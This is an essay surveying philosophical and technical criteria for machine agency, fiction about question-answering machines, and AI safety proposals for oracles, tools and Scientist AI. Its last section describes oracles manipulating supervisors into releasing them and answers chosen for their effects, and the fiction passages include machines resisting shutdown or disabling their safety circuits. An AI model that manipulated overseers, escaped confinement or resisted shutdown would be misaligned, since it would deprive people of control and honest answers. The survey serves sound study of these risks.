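Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer watches a system and compares two kinds of description. A device description lists how the system responds to each input. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Starting from even odds, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

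Here M_agent is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agent descriptions, and M_device is the same for the device descriptions.

One test of this used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent was defined as having the goal of reaching one of the balloons, and a device as choosing its next move only from its last move and what was in front of it. This still allowed over 100 trillion different devices. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation classed it as a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which it could have reached in 36, because so few devices would have ended up there. In another trial, the triangle set off for the magenta balloon and then turned towards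 the green one. An observer would call it a device unless they allowed for changes of goal, in which case they would call it an agent.

This method tests for something close to thin desire, though it infers the goal from behaviour rather than from an internal state. Its result also depends on which goals the observer considers. A triangle trying to see every corner of the grid would probably have looked like a device, because none of the four goals would have explained its route.

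### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a test of this kind considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water very well, but only by accident. They also point out that if a system makes a single choice between two options, its behaviour is so simple that naming a goal can't shorten the description.

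One proposal is that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. For example, a firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe would stay where it was even if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent under this proposal.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting it are:

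- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

The experimenters now swap the odds, so that the cheese is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. This also swaps the chances of getting cheese by going left or right, so a mouse that is after cheese will start going left. It should do the same if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips the opposite way from the one it chose. A mouse that keeps going right despite these changes fails the test, even if it used to get the cheese 70% of the time.

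Kenton and colleagues' method can also identify what the mouse wants for its own sake. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese. This test resembles the experiments that make food less appealing to see whether a rat still presses the lever. It is the best of these tests for thin desire because it distinguishes a system that aims at something from one that merely tends to produce it.

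On this test, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, they count a reinforcement learner's training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it can no longer adapt. Butlin takes the opposite view of the finished policy.

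### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, found that Kenton and colleagues' procedure works only if the researcher includes extra variables for things like the slipperiness of the ice. If the researcher describes the same mouse without them, the procedure finds no agent. MacDermott and colleagues also wanted to measure degrees of goal-directedness, because Dennett's idea is about how well a goal predicts behaviour.

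Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares predictions based on a goal with random guesses. In their simplest example there is no ice. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell where it is and goes towards it 80% of the time. Cheese has a utility of +1, and missing it has a utility of −1. The calculation has four steps:

1. Write down how a mouse that wants cheese would behave at each level of competence, assuming as little else as possible. The probability that it goes towards the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)). At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it becomes more reliable.
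2. Find the β that best predicts the actual mouse. This is ln 2, which gives a probability of 0.8.
3. Average the logarithm of the probability assigned to each move: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
4. Subtract the result for random guessing, ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always turned right would also score 0, because its movements are perfectly predictable without knowing where the cheese is. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would score 0.69, since avoiding it every time is just as unlikely to be an accident as always going to it.

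The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the system was pursuing it. In a larger grid with a cliff, the best possible policy scored 37.8 when only one square counted as the goal and 21.4 when two did.

MacDermott and colleagues warn that a measurement of goal-directedness depends heavily on which outcome the researcher chooses. Almost any system with a fixed response to each input is perfectly goal-directed towards its own outputs, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little. A system may also have a goal that nobody thought to measure.

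Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that doesn't contain any. Nothing it does can affect whether it gets cheese, so its score is 0 however hard it searches. MacDermott and colleagues can accept this because they regard the score as a measure of evidence, and say that a lack of evidence doesn't mean a lack of goals.

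Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the same behaviour can fit several goals, which is harder to answer. A mouse in the grid that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or simply to stop being hungry. Further experiments can separate these goals, for example by offering bread, but someone can always describe the goal more finely. This makes it doubtful that there is one exact description of what the mouse wants. A mouse that runs to cheese may still be more goal-directed than one that wanders.

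### Agency relative to a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that observers must make some choices, which together form a frame of reference, before they can say whether something is an agent. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for minimal agency into four and argue that each depends on such a choice.

Observers must first decide where the system ends. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on how the person is using it. Second, observers must decide which causes to consider before they can say that the system is the source of its actions. Third, they need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Without one, they could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has the goal of doing so, or that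 a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Finally, they must decide what counts as adapting. A fixed policy adapts in the sense that it gives different outputs for different inputs, but the policy itself never changes.

This explains some of the disagreement over whether a finished policy is an agent. Kenton and colleagues would call a trained game player an agent if the observer counts its training as part of the system, but not if the observer counts only the resulting policy. Observers who agree on what the system includes can therefore agree on whether it is an agent.

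Abel and colleagues go further and describe the choices as arbitrary. This is more doubtful, because a bacterium makes its own membrane, which gives a biologist a better reason to draw the boundary there than through the middle of the cell. They leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that Dennett's view might supply a rule for preferring frames that predict or explain well. Agency would then still be relative to a frame, but some frames would be better than others. None of this bears on whether agents need feelings or curiosity. Abel and colleagues require a goal, but what counts as having one depends on the frame.

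### Modelling the outcomes of possible actions

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model counterfactual outcomes of its actions, meaning that it can work out what would happen if it took one action or another. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) also treats this ability as a hallmark of genuine agency, and gives the example of a robot taxi that compares routes until it finds one that will arrive on time.

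This criterion is demanding. A thermostat fails it, and so does the pump controller, which stores how good each action is but not what the action leads to. A bacterium probably fails too, since it compares the present with the recent past but doesn't seem to represent what would happen if it swam elsewhere. The proposal works better as an account of deliberation than of all agency.

The criterion also does not directly involve desire. A flood simulator could work out the result of opening each gate in a dam without favouring any result. Even if someone connected it to the gates, it would do nothing until it had some way of ranking the results. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* includes this ranking step by requiring an agent to select the option that best advances its goals. Neither account includes curiosity. An agent might explore to build its model, but a designer could also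 supply the model.

### Dung's five dimensions

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, doubts that any single criterion is enough, and describes agency along five dimensions.

- **Goal-directedness.** At the minimal level, a system aims for certain states in many different situations and maintains them when something disturbs them. Dung follows Dennett here, but holds that the patterns are there whether or not anyone interprets them. At a higher level, the system represents outcomes and their value and works out which action is best.
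- **Autonomy.** The system can start acting without a prompt, and at a higher level it relies on what it has learned more than on what its designers put in.
- **Efficacy.** The system affects the world without a person carrying out its suggestions. A system that acts only in a virtual world has low efficacy.
- **Planning.** The system has learned to do things for the sake of later results, as Butlin requires, and it scores higher the further ahead it can plan.
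- **Intentionality.** The system acts for reasons. Dung proposes that it is enough to have beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons and then endorse or revise them.

Dung treats goal-directedness as the most basic dimension. A robot that moves entirely at random is not an agent, even if it starts itself and knocks things over, because its movements serve no purpose. A system can score high on some of the other four dimensions and low on others. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, plans and reflects like anyone else but has little efficacy. On this account, one system is more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one.

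Minimal goal-directedness resembles desire in the thin sense, and none of the dimensions is defined in terms of feeling or consciousness. Dung doesn't list curiosity as a dimension, although a highly autonomous system must be able to learn.

The account is useful for describing mixed cases without having to classify them as agents or non-agents, but some of its scores are hard to justify. Dung says that a pocket calculator has no goal because it doesn't keep seeking out any state, yet credits large language models with the goal of predicting text accurately. A model that only predicts the next word doesn't obviously seek out any state either. Treating the two differently would be easier to justify if ascribing a goal to the language model helped us predict what it does, but we seem to predict it just as well by saying that it continues text in a likely way.

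### Five systems compared

The table applies these criteria to a thermostat, a search engine that ranks pages by a fixed formula, AlexNet, a game player like DQN that has finished learning, and a language agent. It assumes that the language agent's model was trained by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks. Some entries are the authors' own judgments, and the rest follow from their definitions, some more securely than others.

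| Criterion | Thermostat | Search engine | AlexNet | Game player | Language agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | Borderline | No, its design predicts it as well | No, its design predicts it as well | Yes | Yes |
| Dretske's learning condition | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Butlin's instrumental view | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Orseau and colleagues' comparison | Borderline | Device, if the formula is short | Agent, by the argument about AlphaGo | Agent | Agent, if a goal explains its steps |
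| Kenton and colleagues' test | No, unless one includes its designers | No, unless one includes its designers | No, unless one includes its designers | No, unless one includes its training | Yes, if it changes its method when its commands have new effects |
| MacDermott and colleagues' measure | High for room temperature | High for relevant results | High for correct labels | High for game score | Depends on the outcome chosen |
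| Modelling outcomes | No | No | No | No | Yes, if it predicts what its commands will do |
| Dung's dimensions | Minimal goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy | Probably none | Probably none | Goal-directedness, autonomy, some planning, low efficacy | Some of the first four, intentionality uncertain |

Part of the disagreement is about what kind of evidence counts. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, distinguishes two approaches. Some researchers, like physiologists, ask what internal organisation a system needs in order to act. Others, like field biologists studying a new species, rely only on observing what the system does. MacDermott and colleagues' measure takes the second approach, so a thermostat can get the highest score possible for a choice between two options. The proposal about modelling outcomes takes the first, so it excludes the thermostat regardless of how well it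 controls the temperature. Dretske and Butlin add a requirement about the system's past, which cannot be checked by observing the finished system's behaviour or examining its internal organisation.

The criteria disagree about AlexNet for a different reason. Orseau and colleagues compare explaining a system by a goal only with explaining it by a list of responses. AlexNet's list would be very long, so "it wants to label pictures correctly" is a much simpler explanation. That advantage disappears if the observer can also use Dennett's design stance and say "its makers built it to label pictures correctly". The same objection applies less strongly to AlphaGo's policy network, because its moves work together over a whole game to bring about a win, while AlexNet's labels are independent of one another.

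Language agents are the hardest to classify because much depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends assessing the model, the program around it, its environment and its user together, since changing the available commands can alter the results without changing the model. The combined system might pass Kenton and colleagues' test even if the model alone does not. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, says that systems become more agentive when they have better ways of keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour directed at one purpose, and that accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked this. A language model may give inconsistent answers when a prompt is reworded, which makes it harder to credit the model with one stable goal. Experiments are needed to determine whether present models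 have such goals.

### Does any criterion require curiosity?

None of the criteria in the table requires curiosity, but some require a system to have gathered information. A mouse can pass Kenton and colleagues' test only if it finds out that the cheese has moved. It might find out by trying the other side, but a person in the same position could be told. The pump controller that learned by Q-learning had to try stopping the pump before its stored values favored stopping, and a random choice was enough to make it do so.

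One proposal comes close to making curiosity part of agency. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) discusses systems that try to take a wide range of actions and reach a wide range of states, without pursuing an outside reward. It suggests that these systems could have greater agency than reward-seekers because their drive comes from within. A reward-seeker could still be an agent, since the claim is about degrees of agency. Seeking variety is also not the same as wanting to find something out.

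*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) includes both curiosity and empowerment in its definition of agency. But accounts based on active inference usually score plans partly by the information they are likely to yield, so something like curiosity is already built in. To show that agency requires curiosity, one would have to explain what a system without it fails to do. A clerk who renews parking permits can pursue an aim, correct her mistakes and change her routine when the rules change without being curious about anything.

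## How does fiction tell answering machines from agents?

A novelist can decide what a machine wants, while someone studying a real machine has to infer what it wants, if anything, from its behaviour or its workings. If Robert Sheckley writes that a machine is eager to answer questions, then it is eager. Writers can therefore separate things that usually go together, such as knowing a great deal and wanting something. Their machines differ in four ways: who starts their activity, what they want, whether they look for anything that nobody asked for, and what changes them.

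### Machines that wait for a question

In *Ask a Foolish Question* (1953), Sheckley describes Answerer, a machine that knows everything. An ancient race built it to serve less sophisticated races and then disappeared, leaving it alone on its planet to wait for visitors. Lek, whose people have always gathered a substance called purple into a mound, asks what the mound is for. Lingman, a biologist, asks what life is, and Morran, a physicist, asks whether the universe is expanding. None of them gets a useful answer, because their questions rest on a false picture of the world. Lingman compares himself to someone who asks why he was born under Scorpio and expects an explanation in terms of the zodiac. The story ends with the thought that to ask a question, you must already know most of the answer.

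Answerer knows what its visitors should have asked, and mutters the right questions and their answers to itself. But its builders allowed it to answer only valid questions, not to repair bad ones, so it can't comply when Morran tells it to answer in its own terms. It wants to answer, and the closest it comes to pursuing anything is when it "hopefully" tells a group of creatures to rephrase a muddled question about distance. Answerer therefore has a desire in the thick sense but can do almost nothing about it, like Strawson's Weather Watchers, who hope for sun but cannot act. It has no curiosity, because it has nothing left to find out.

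In *Snow Crash* (1992), Stephenson gives the hacker Hiro Protagonist an assistant called the Librarian, a program that looks like a friendly man of about fifty. According to the novel, the only thing he can't do is think. He can recite an ancient Sumerian text in translation, but he refuses to summarise, speculate or judge. When Hiro asks whether Sumerian would sound like speaking in tongues, the Librarian tells him to ask someone real. He once seems to give a summary, but then explains that he was quoting one by Lagos, the researcher who programmed him.

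The Librarian's refusals aren't entirely consistent. When Hiro asks how Lagos's collection of Sumerian material relates to viruses, the Librarian says that explaining this would take creativity and discretion, which he lacks. Later Hiro works out that something might have spread among the Sumerians and damaged their ability to process their language, as a virus spreads between computers. Only then does the Librarian mention that Lagos thought a certain incantation was such a virus. He could have quoted Lagos when Hiro first asked. Like Answerer's visitors, Hiro has to get most of the way to the answer before the machine will give it. In its plot summary, the reference publisher EBSCO calls the Librarian nearly omniscient but credits the discovery to Hiro.

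The Librarian offers some things unasked. He remarks that "disaster" originally meant a bad star, and apologises for being fond of non sequiturs. He also learns from experience, and says that for the most part he writes himself. But in these scenes he has no project of his own to pursue when Hiro is busy. When Hiro takes a phone call, the Librarian tells him to take his time, and Stephenson adds that the Librarian could wait a million years. If he has a desire in the thin sense, it lasts only as long as the request he is working on.

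In the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, a question-answering machine and an artificial agent serve on the same ship. The ship's computer mostly answers when the crew speak to it. Data, an android officer, paints, keeps a cat and spends years trying to become more human. In the 1989 episode "The Measure of a Man", Data resigns so that a scientist can't take him apart. The scientist objects that nobody would let the ship's computer refuse a refit, and the judge replies that the computer is property but that Data may not be. Both machines can talk and have a great deal of information, so neither trait distinguishes them. Emotion may not distinguish them either, because Data says he has none. He clearly has aims, although the way he treats his cat makes it hard to believe that he doesn't care about anything.

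### Machines that go beyond answering

*A Logic Named Joe* (Leinster, 1946) is set in a town where every home has a "logic", a screen and keyboard connected to an enormous store of facts. People use logics for phone calls, weather forecasts and their children's homework. One of them, Joe, leaves the factory with an undetectable fault. The family that owns him goes out and leaves him switched on, and two hours later logics begin to announce a new service that will tell people how to do anything they want. Joe has also disabled the circuits that block dangerous questions. A repairman who asks, as a joke, how to get rid of his wife receives a recipe for a poison that kills only blonde women. A fourteen-year-old gets plans for a counterfeiting machine, and a drunk learns of a cure that makes him rich.

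The narrator, a repairman, thinks that Joe has ambition and "wants to work right". But he is guessing, since he never discusses it with Joe and says that he is picturing what Joe did alone in the flat. Much of what happens would also fit a more mundane explanation, that the fault only changed some connections and so let the logics combine facts more freely.

One episode is harder to explain that way, and it is the story's best evidence that Joe pursues goals. A woman called Laurine asks how to find a man she used to call Ducky, and the tank has no record under that name. Joe tells her to leave her logic on. Logics then start asking other people for their names, and when the narrator enters his, the screen asks whether anyone ever called him Ducky. Joe cannot look up the answer, so he finds a way to collect it from the public. He explores here only as a means to that answer, like the controller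 that ran the pump at half speed to find a leak.

Joe does not seem to have a goal of protecting himself. The narrator suspects that a single odd logic is causing the trouble, so he asks a coin-operated logic whether one could be modified to help with long-term planning, and where he could find one. It gives him the family's address, and the narrator collects Joe and locks him in his cellar. Joe's network reveals his location as readily as it told a bank president how to rob his own bank. If the narrator is right about him, Joe is an agent whose only aim is to answer people as well as possible. Most of the harm comes from what people do with the answers.

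In Isaac Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), Multivac, a giant computer that helps run the Earth and predicts crimes before they happen, gives a boy instructions that would lead to its own destruction. The officials who stop him don't understand why until one of them asks Multivac what it wants, and it answers that it wants to die. Multivac had a desire and a plan, but it carried out the plan by answering a question from someone who had come for advice, so anyone who looked only at the form of its outputs would have seen a machine that answers questions.

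### An unanswered question as a goal

Cooperman's *Insufficient Data for a Meaningful Answer* describes the Multivac of another Asimov story, *The Last Question*, as a supercomputer whose function is to answer questions. This description fits the beginning of the story better than the end. In 2061, two technicians bet on whether anyone could ever reverse entropy, which will eventually make all the stars run down. They ask Multivac, and it replies that it has insufficient data for a meaningful answer. Over the next ten trillion years, people put the question to Multivac's successors five more times and get the same reply. One of them, a father trying to calm his children, tells them that the computer will take care of everything.

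Late in the story, humanity has become something like a single mind and tells the current machine, the Cosmic AC, to collect more data. The AC replies that it has been doing so for a hundred billion years, though Asimov doesn't show anyone giving that order earlier. The question seems to have worked as a standing order, guiding data collection and passing from each machine to its successor. It works as a desire in the thin sense, with an answer as the target. Usually a question gives an answering machine a target only until it replies, but this question never gets a proper reply, so the target stays in place.

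It is less clear whether the machine is curious. Asimov uses the word "curiosity" for a human mind, Zee Prime, who longs to see the galaxy where humanity began, finds that it looks like any other, and never wants to see it again. The last machine, AC, is much more persistent. Asimov writes that it exists only for the sake of the one question it has not answered, and it keeps working after the last human mind has merged with it and nobody is left to tell. This resembles the machine that tried the unknown lever on its last pull, except that AC finds a use for its answer. It decides to answer by demonstration, says "Let there be light", and restarts the universe.

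Nobody had asked AC to do this, only whether it was possible or how someone might do it. If AC was working towards a new universe all along, it wanted the answer to complete a job for humanity. If it wanted the answer first and found a use for it afterwards, it was curious. The text allows both readings, and in either case AC is no longer a machine that only returns information.

The entry for Asimov's *The Last Question* in Inventaire, an online book database, mentions Fredric Brown's "Answer", a shorter story from two years earlier that is often compared with Asimov's. Brown's characters connect all the computers in the universe and ask whether there is a God. The machine replies that there is now, and lightning kills the man who tries to switch it off. Brown doesn't explain why a machine that knew so much would also want to stay on, while Asimov's story at least suggests where its machine's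 goal came from.

### Curiosity and attachment

Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) consists largely of lectures by a supercomputer that the American military built to plan strategy. Golem has no interest in strategy and would rather talk about human evolution and the limits of intelligence. It is an agent led by inquiry rather than by its makers' purpose.

Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) shows where such interests might come from. A company called Blue Gamma breeds "digients" and sells them as pets. They are digital creatures that live in a virtual world and learn from experience, and Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper, trains them. When some digients get to use a robot body, they explore the real world without being told to. Jax examines the hairs on Ana's arm and the pores on her face, and Polo spends his time feeling the gritty treads on the office stairs. The digients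 touch so much that the sensor pads in the robot's fingers wear out before any other part.

The digients also become attached to people. When Jax learns that Ana's employer pays her to train other digients, he asks for a job so that he can pay her to play with him more. But wanting something from people does not always make a digient kind to others. An owner praises her digient, Natasha, for hugging another that has fallen over and is crying. Natasha then pushes over a third digient so that she can give it a similar hug, this time for a reward, and looks round for praise.

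A rival company's digients each have one consuming interest. A digient called Drayta says "Wanna solve puzzles" when Jax asks him what kind of puzzles he likes, and gets anxious when there are none to solve. Andro, a personal assistant, will work only for the man who trained him. His buyers try a filter that makes them look and sound like that man, but it never fools him for more than a couple of hours. Drayta and Andro may well want these things more intensely than Jax wants anything, but they have no interest in the rest of the world, so the story treats wanting and curiosity as different things.

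Chiang is also cautious about what curiosity can achieve. Researchers in the story put copies of literate digients on private islands with libraries and software, run them at high speed, and wait for a civilisation to develop. At first the digients keep up their school routines out of habit. But with nobody to encourage them, they stop studying, turn every object into a toy, and gradually lose their skills. The researchers then add incentives and hardships, but no group makes much technical progress. Derek thinks minds need other minds to develop them, while the researchers blame a gap in the digients' genetic code.

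The best argument in the story is about who owns a desire. A company offers to pay for new software that the digients badly need if it can sell copies of them with altered likes. Derek tells Marco, one of the digients in his care, that this would be wrong. Marco disagrees, saying he likes everything he now likes "because Blue Gamma made me like". Derek replies that Blue Gamma made Marco like food but didn't choose which kind, and Marco says that isn't very different.

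Marco has a point, because nobody chooses their first likes. If a desire belonged to an agent only when the agent had chosen it, human beings would have few desires of their own. This is a problem for anyone who argues that a machine can't be an agent because its designers set its goals. Ana's objection is better than Derek's. A customer could keep restoring an earlier copy of the digient and adjusting it until its preferences suited him, so he would never have to take them into account. For Ana, who gave a digient its first likes matters less than whether other people have to respect the likes it develops later.

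Customers in the story seem to want machines with narrow desires, just enough to do the work. A gamer enjoys watching Jax sing but would buy a copy only if Jax learned to solve puzzles. After years of retraining, a version of Andro that will work for anyone sells hundreds of thousands of copies. Wolfe (2010), in *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Ted Chiang*, observes that the companies see digients as products, not sentient beings, and suggests that Chiang could almost have called the story "The Lifecycle of Software Products".

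### What the writers separate and what they run together

The table gives answers to the four questions for the six machines whose stories say most about them.

| Machine | Who starts its activity | What it wants | Does it look for anything unasked? | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerer | Its visitors | To answer questions | No, it already knows everything | Nothing |
| The Librarian | Hiro | Nothing clear beyond the current request | No, but he volunteers odd facts | Experience and orders |
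| Joe | Joe, once someone switches him on | To "work right", in the narrator's opinion | Yes, in the tank and among the public | A factory fault made him unusual |
| Multivac and its successors | People at first, later the open question | An answer to the last question | Yes, but the search serves an old request | Each machine designs the next |
| Drayta | Drayta | To solve puzzles | Only more puzzles | Training |
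| Jax | Jax, and Ana in lessons | Ana's company, play, dancing | Yes, almost anything new | Experience, teaching, and edits by his owners |

Answerer wants something but doesn't explore. Joe explores to fulfil a request, while Polo strokes the stairs for no further purpose. The Librarian changes with experience but has no lasting aim, so learning isn't enough to give a machine a goal. Answerer's silence shows that a machine may say little because it is obeying a rule, not because it has nothing to say.

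The writers are less careful about voice and will. The Librarian rocks on his feet and raises his eyebrows expectantly, so he seems keen to help. Hiro suspects the Librarian is making fun of him, then reminds himself that software can't do that. Neither the impression of keenness nor Hiro's reminder is well supported, because the eyebrows reflect what a designer thought users would like, and being software doesn't settle what a program can do. Asimov has Multivac sort data with "contented lazy clickings", which makes it sound like a creature at rest long before the question starts to function as its goal. Joe probably has the strongest will of these three machines but hardly any voice of his own, and he appears mostly as polite notices on other people's screens.

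Fictional machines also tend to gain knowledge and ambition together. In Leinster's story, a single fault makes Joe better at combining facts and gives him a wish to be useful. Those are different changes, because a more accurate flood simulator still wouldn't prefer one result to another. Leinster's plot needs both, since a cleverer Joe who waited for questions would have caused much less trouble. Brown goes further and has a machine acquire a will simply by becoming large enough. Lem and Chiang do better at separating intelligence from ambition. Golem's intelligence makes it less useful for the job its makers intended, and Drayta is excellent at puzzles without wanting anything else.

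Most of these writers also give feelings to the machines that want things. Answerer hopes, and the narrator imagines Joe buzzing happily to himself. Data, who has goals but no feelings, is the main exception. Such a machine is harder to write, because readers follow characters partly by imagining how they feel.

### Why a story is not evidence about real machines

Stories can still affect what people expect of real machines. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about intelligent machines and found hopes paired with fears, such as the hope that AI will give people power over others and the fear that it will rise against them. They argued that such ideas can influence how people develop and regulate AI even when the ideas have little to do with the technology. The Computer History Museum says it is difficult to trace particular technologies to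 science fiction, but much easier to find people who first came to love science through it.

The museum considers Leinster's story more prescient than most, but notes that few such writers were trying to predict the future. They mostly wrote about older themes, such as people's dependence on their tools and the fear of losing control of them. When the narrator of Leinster's story begs a technician to shut down the tank, the technician refuses because every business in the country depends on it. This is a good scene about dependence, and it would have worked nearly as well if the narrator had asked for the electricity to be shut off.

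Readers can also easily remember a story's successes and forget its mistakes. Leinster described networked screens in people's homes decades before they existed. But the narrator of the same story also says that logics can't lie and can no more make a mistake than any other computing machine, and chatbots now sometimes invent references.

Fiction is a biased sample of answering machines, because a machine that answers each question correctly and then does nothing gives a writer little to work with. Sheckley gets a story out of such a machine by making its answers useless, and Stephenson does so by giving the interesting thoughts to Hiro. Other writers let the machine want something. Writers need something to happen, so even if most answering machines in fiction develop desires, that isn't evidence of how often real ones would.

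A story, like a philosopher's thought experiment, can test whether two ideas must go together. If Answerer makes sense, a thing can want to answer without being curious. If Drayta makes sense, a thing can act eagerly on one interest and ignore everything else. But the test depends on whether the description is coherent, and Sheckley never has to say how a machine could know everything or what the right questions were.

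## Can a powerful system answer questions and want nothing?

Sheckley's Answerer is eager to reply, but people who have tried to design real answering machines disagree about whether such machines should want anything. Some have proposed a system that has goals but is confined to answering questions. Others have proposed a system with no goals, which nobody would need to confine. The second group has to explain how a system could become good at answering hard questions without acquiring a goal in the process.

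### Oracles and tools

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, use "oracle" to mean an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They found that even this narrow role presents considerable challenges. One reason is that an answer can change what people do. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) pessimistically assumes that at least one of an oracle's possible outputs would eventually lead to its release, perhaps through bribery or through advice with subtle side effects. In informal experiments, a person playing an oracle persuaded a supervisor to let it out surprisingly often.

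An oracle might be dangerous even if all it wanted was to answer questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Dreams of Friendliness*, imagines one that fills the universe with tiny agents so that it can answer their simple questions. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern recounts Nick Bostrom's worries that an oracle could steer its users towards easy questions, or simplify the world to make it easier to predict.

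*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) describes one proposed remedy, the counterfactual oracle. Its designers reward it only when nobody sees its answer, so it gains nothing by trying to manipulate a reader. The paper suggests studying oracles through chess. Each player gets an AI adviser that may secretly be trying to make them lose, and the risk is high enough that always obeying the adviser would be worse than always ignoring it. A player might still benefit by accepting only moves whose merits she can see once the adviser suggests them, though this would protect her much less against traps too deep for her to see.

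Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that this whole discussion assumed a machine with motives. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and has no reason to trick anybody. Karnofsky called such a system a tool and compared it with an agent as follows:

1. Both work out which action would score highest on some measure, given the data.
2. The tool then displays that action and its likely results. The agent carries it out.

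On this view, it is a mistake to say that the tool wants anything, however clever the first step becomes.

Yudkowsky replied that most of the difficulty lies in the word "displays". A chess computer's full reason for moving a pawn may be a tree of billions of positions, too many for a person to read. The tool therefore has to select an explanation, and its designers have to define what makes one explanation better than another. If the tool selects whichever explanation leads to the best outcome, it may tell the user something false that has good effects. Rewarding accuracy does not remove the problem either. Yudkowsky borrowed an example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system replies that death is near and certain, having predicted that the patient will despair and make this come true, which would end the disease at no cost.

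This is a serious objection to any system that chooses its words by predicting how the reader will react. It does not apply to Google Maps, which does not predict what the driver will do after seeing the route. So the important question is whether any part of the system or its training selects answers for their effects.

### Taking an agent apart

Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that very capable AI could consist of many services, each with a limited job such as translating a document or testing a circuit. Some services would develop others. Together, the services could do almost anything people asked, but none of them would need a long-term goal.

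In 2024 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas described more exactly what such a division would separate. They list four things an agent needs, using the example of someone making tea. Her goal is to drink a cup of tea. Her hands and legs give her implementation capacity. Her situational awareness includes knowing where the kettle is, and her planning capacity lets her work out that she should go downstairs and switch it on.

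The goal, situational awareness and planning behind a person's action often come from different sources. A doctor supplies the situational awareness by running tests and the planning by prescribing tablets, while the patient supplies the goal and takes the tablets. A language agent usually gets its goal from its user as a line of text. Planning also doesn't require sharing the plan's goal, since a homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in without wanting to burgle the house.

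But doctors and homeowners have goals of their own, which is why people worry about an adviser's conflicts of interest. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think it may be hard in practice to train a strong general planner without accidentally giving it some goal. The parts are also less separate than they appear in the list. Someone who can't find the kettle has to plan how to look for it, and someone who wanted a biscuit would look for something else. So a system that supplies situational awareness without having any goal needs another way to determine what is worth knowing.

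### Recording who said what

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out Scientist AI, the most detailed design for a system that knows a great deal and wants nothing. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The paper gives requirements and proofs for such a system but no working version.

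Bengio and colleagues think that current language models pick up unintended goals in two ways. The models first learn to imitate text written by people with desires, and may learn to imitate those desires too. Later training then rewards answers that human evaluators like, and so rewards answers for their effect on people. The Predictor's training is meant to avoid both.

To avoid imitation, a program first turns every source into a record of something that happened. It records direct measurements, the results of computations and proved statements as facts. It records almost everything else as a report that a person or organisation said something, with the source and date. Even a greeting such as "Hello!" then becomes a statement that can be true or false, such as "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" When the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the program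 records only that the society's website claimed this in 2025. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that announces its product is safe. The announcement is evidence about the product, but doesn't settle whether it is safe. Similarly, if a robot in a story begs to stay switched on, the program records only that the story contains this plea.

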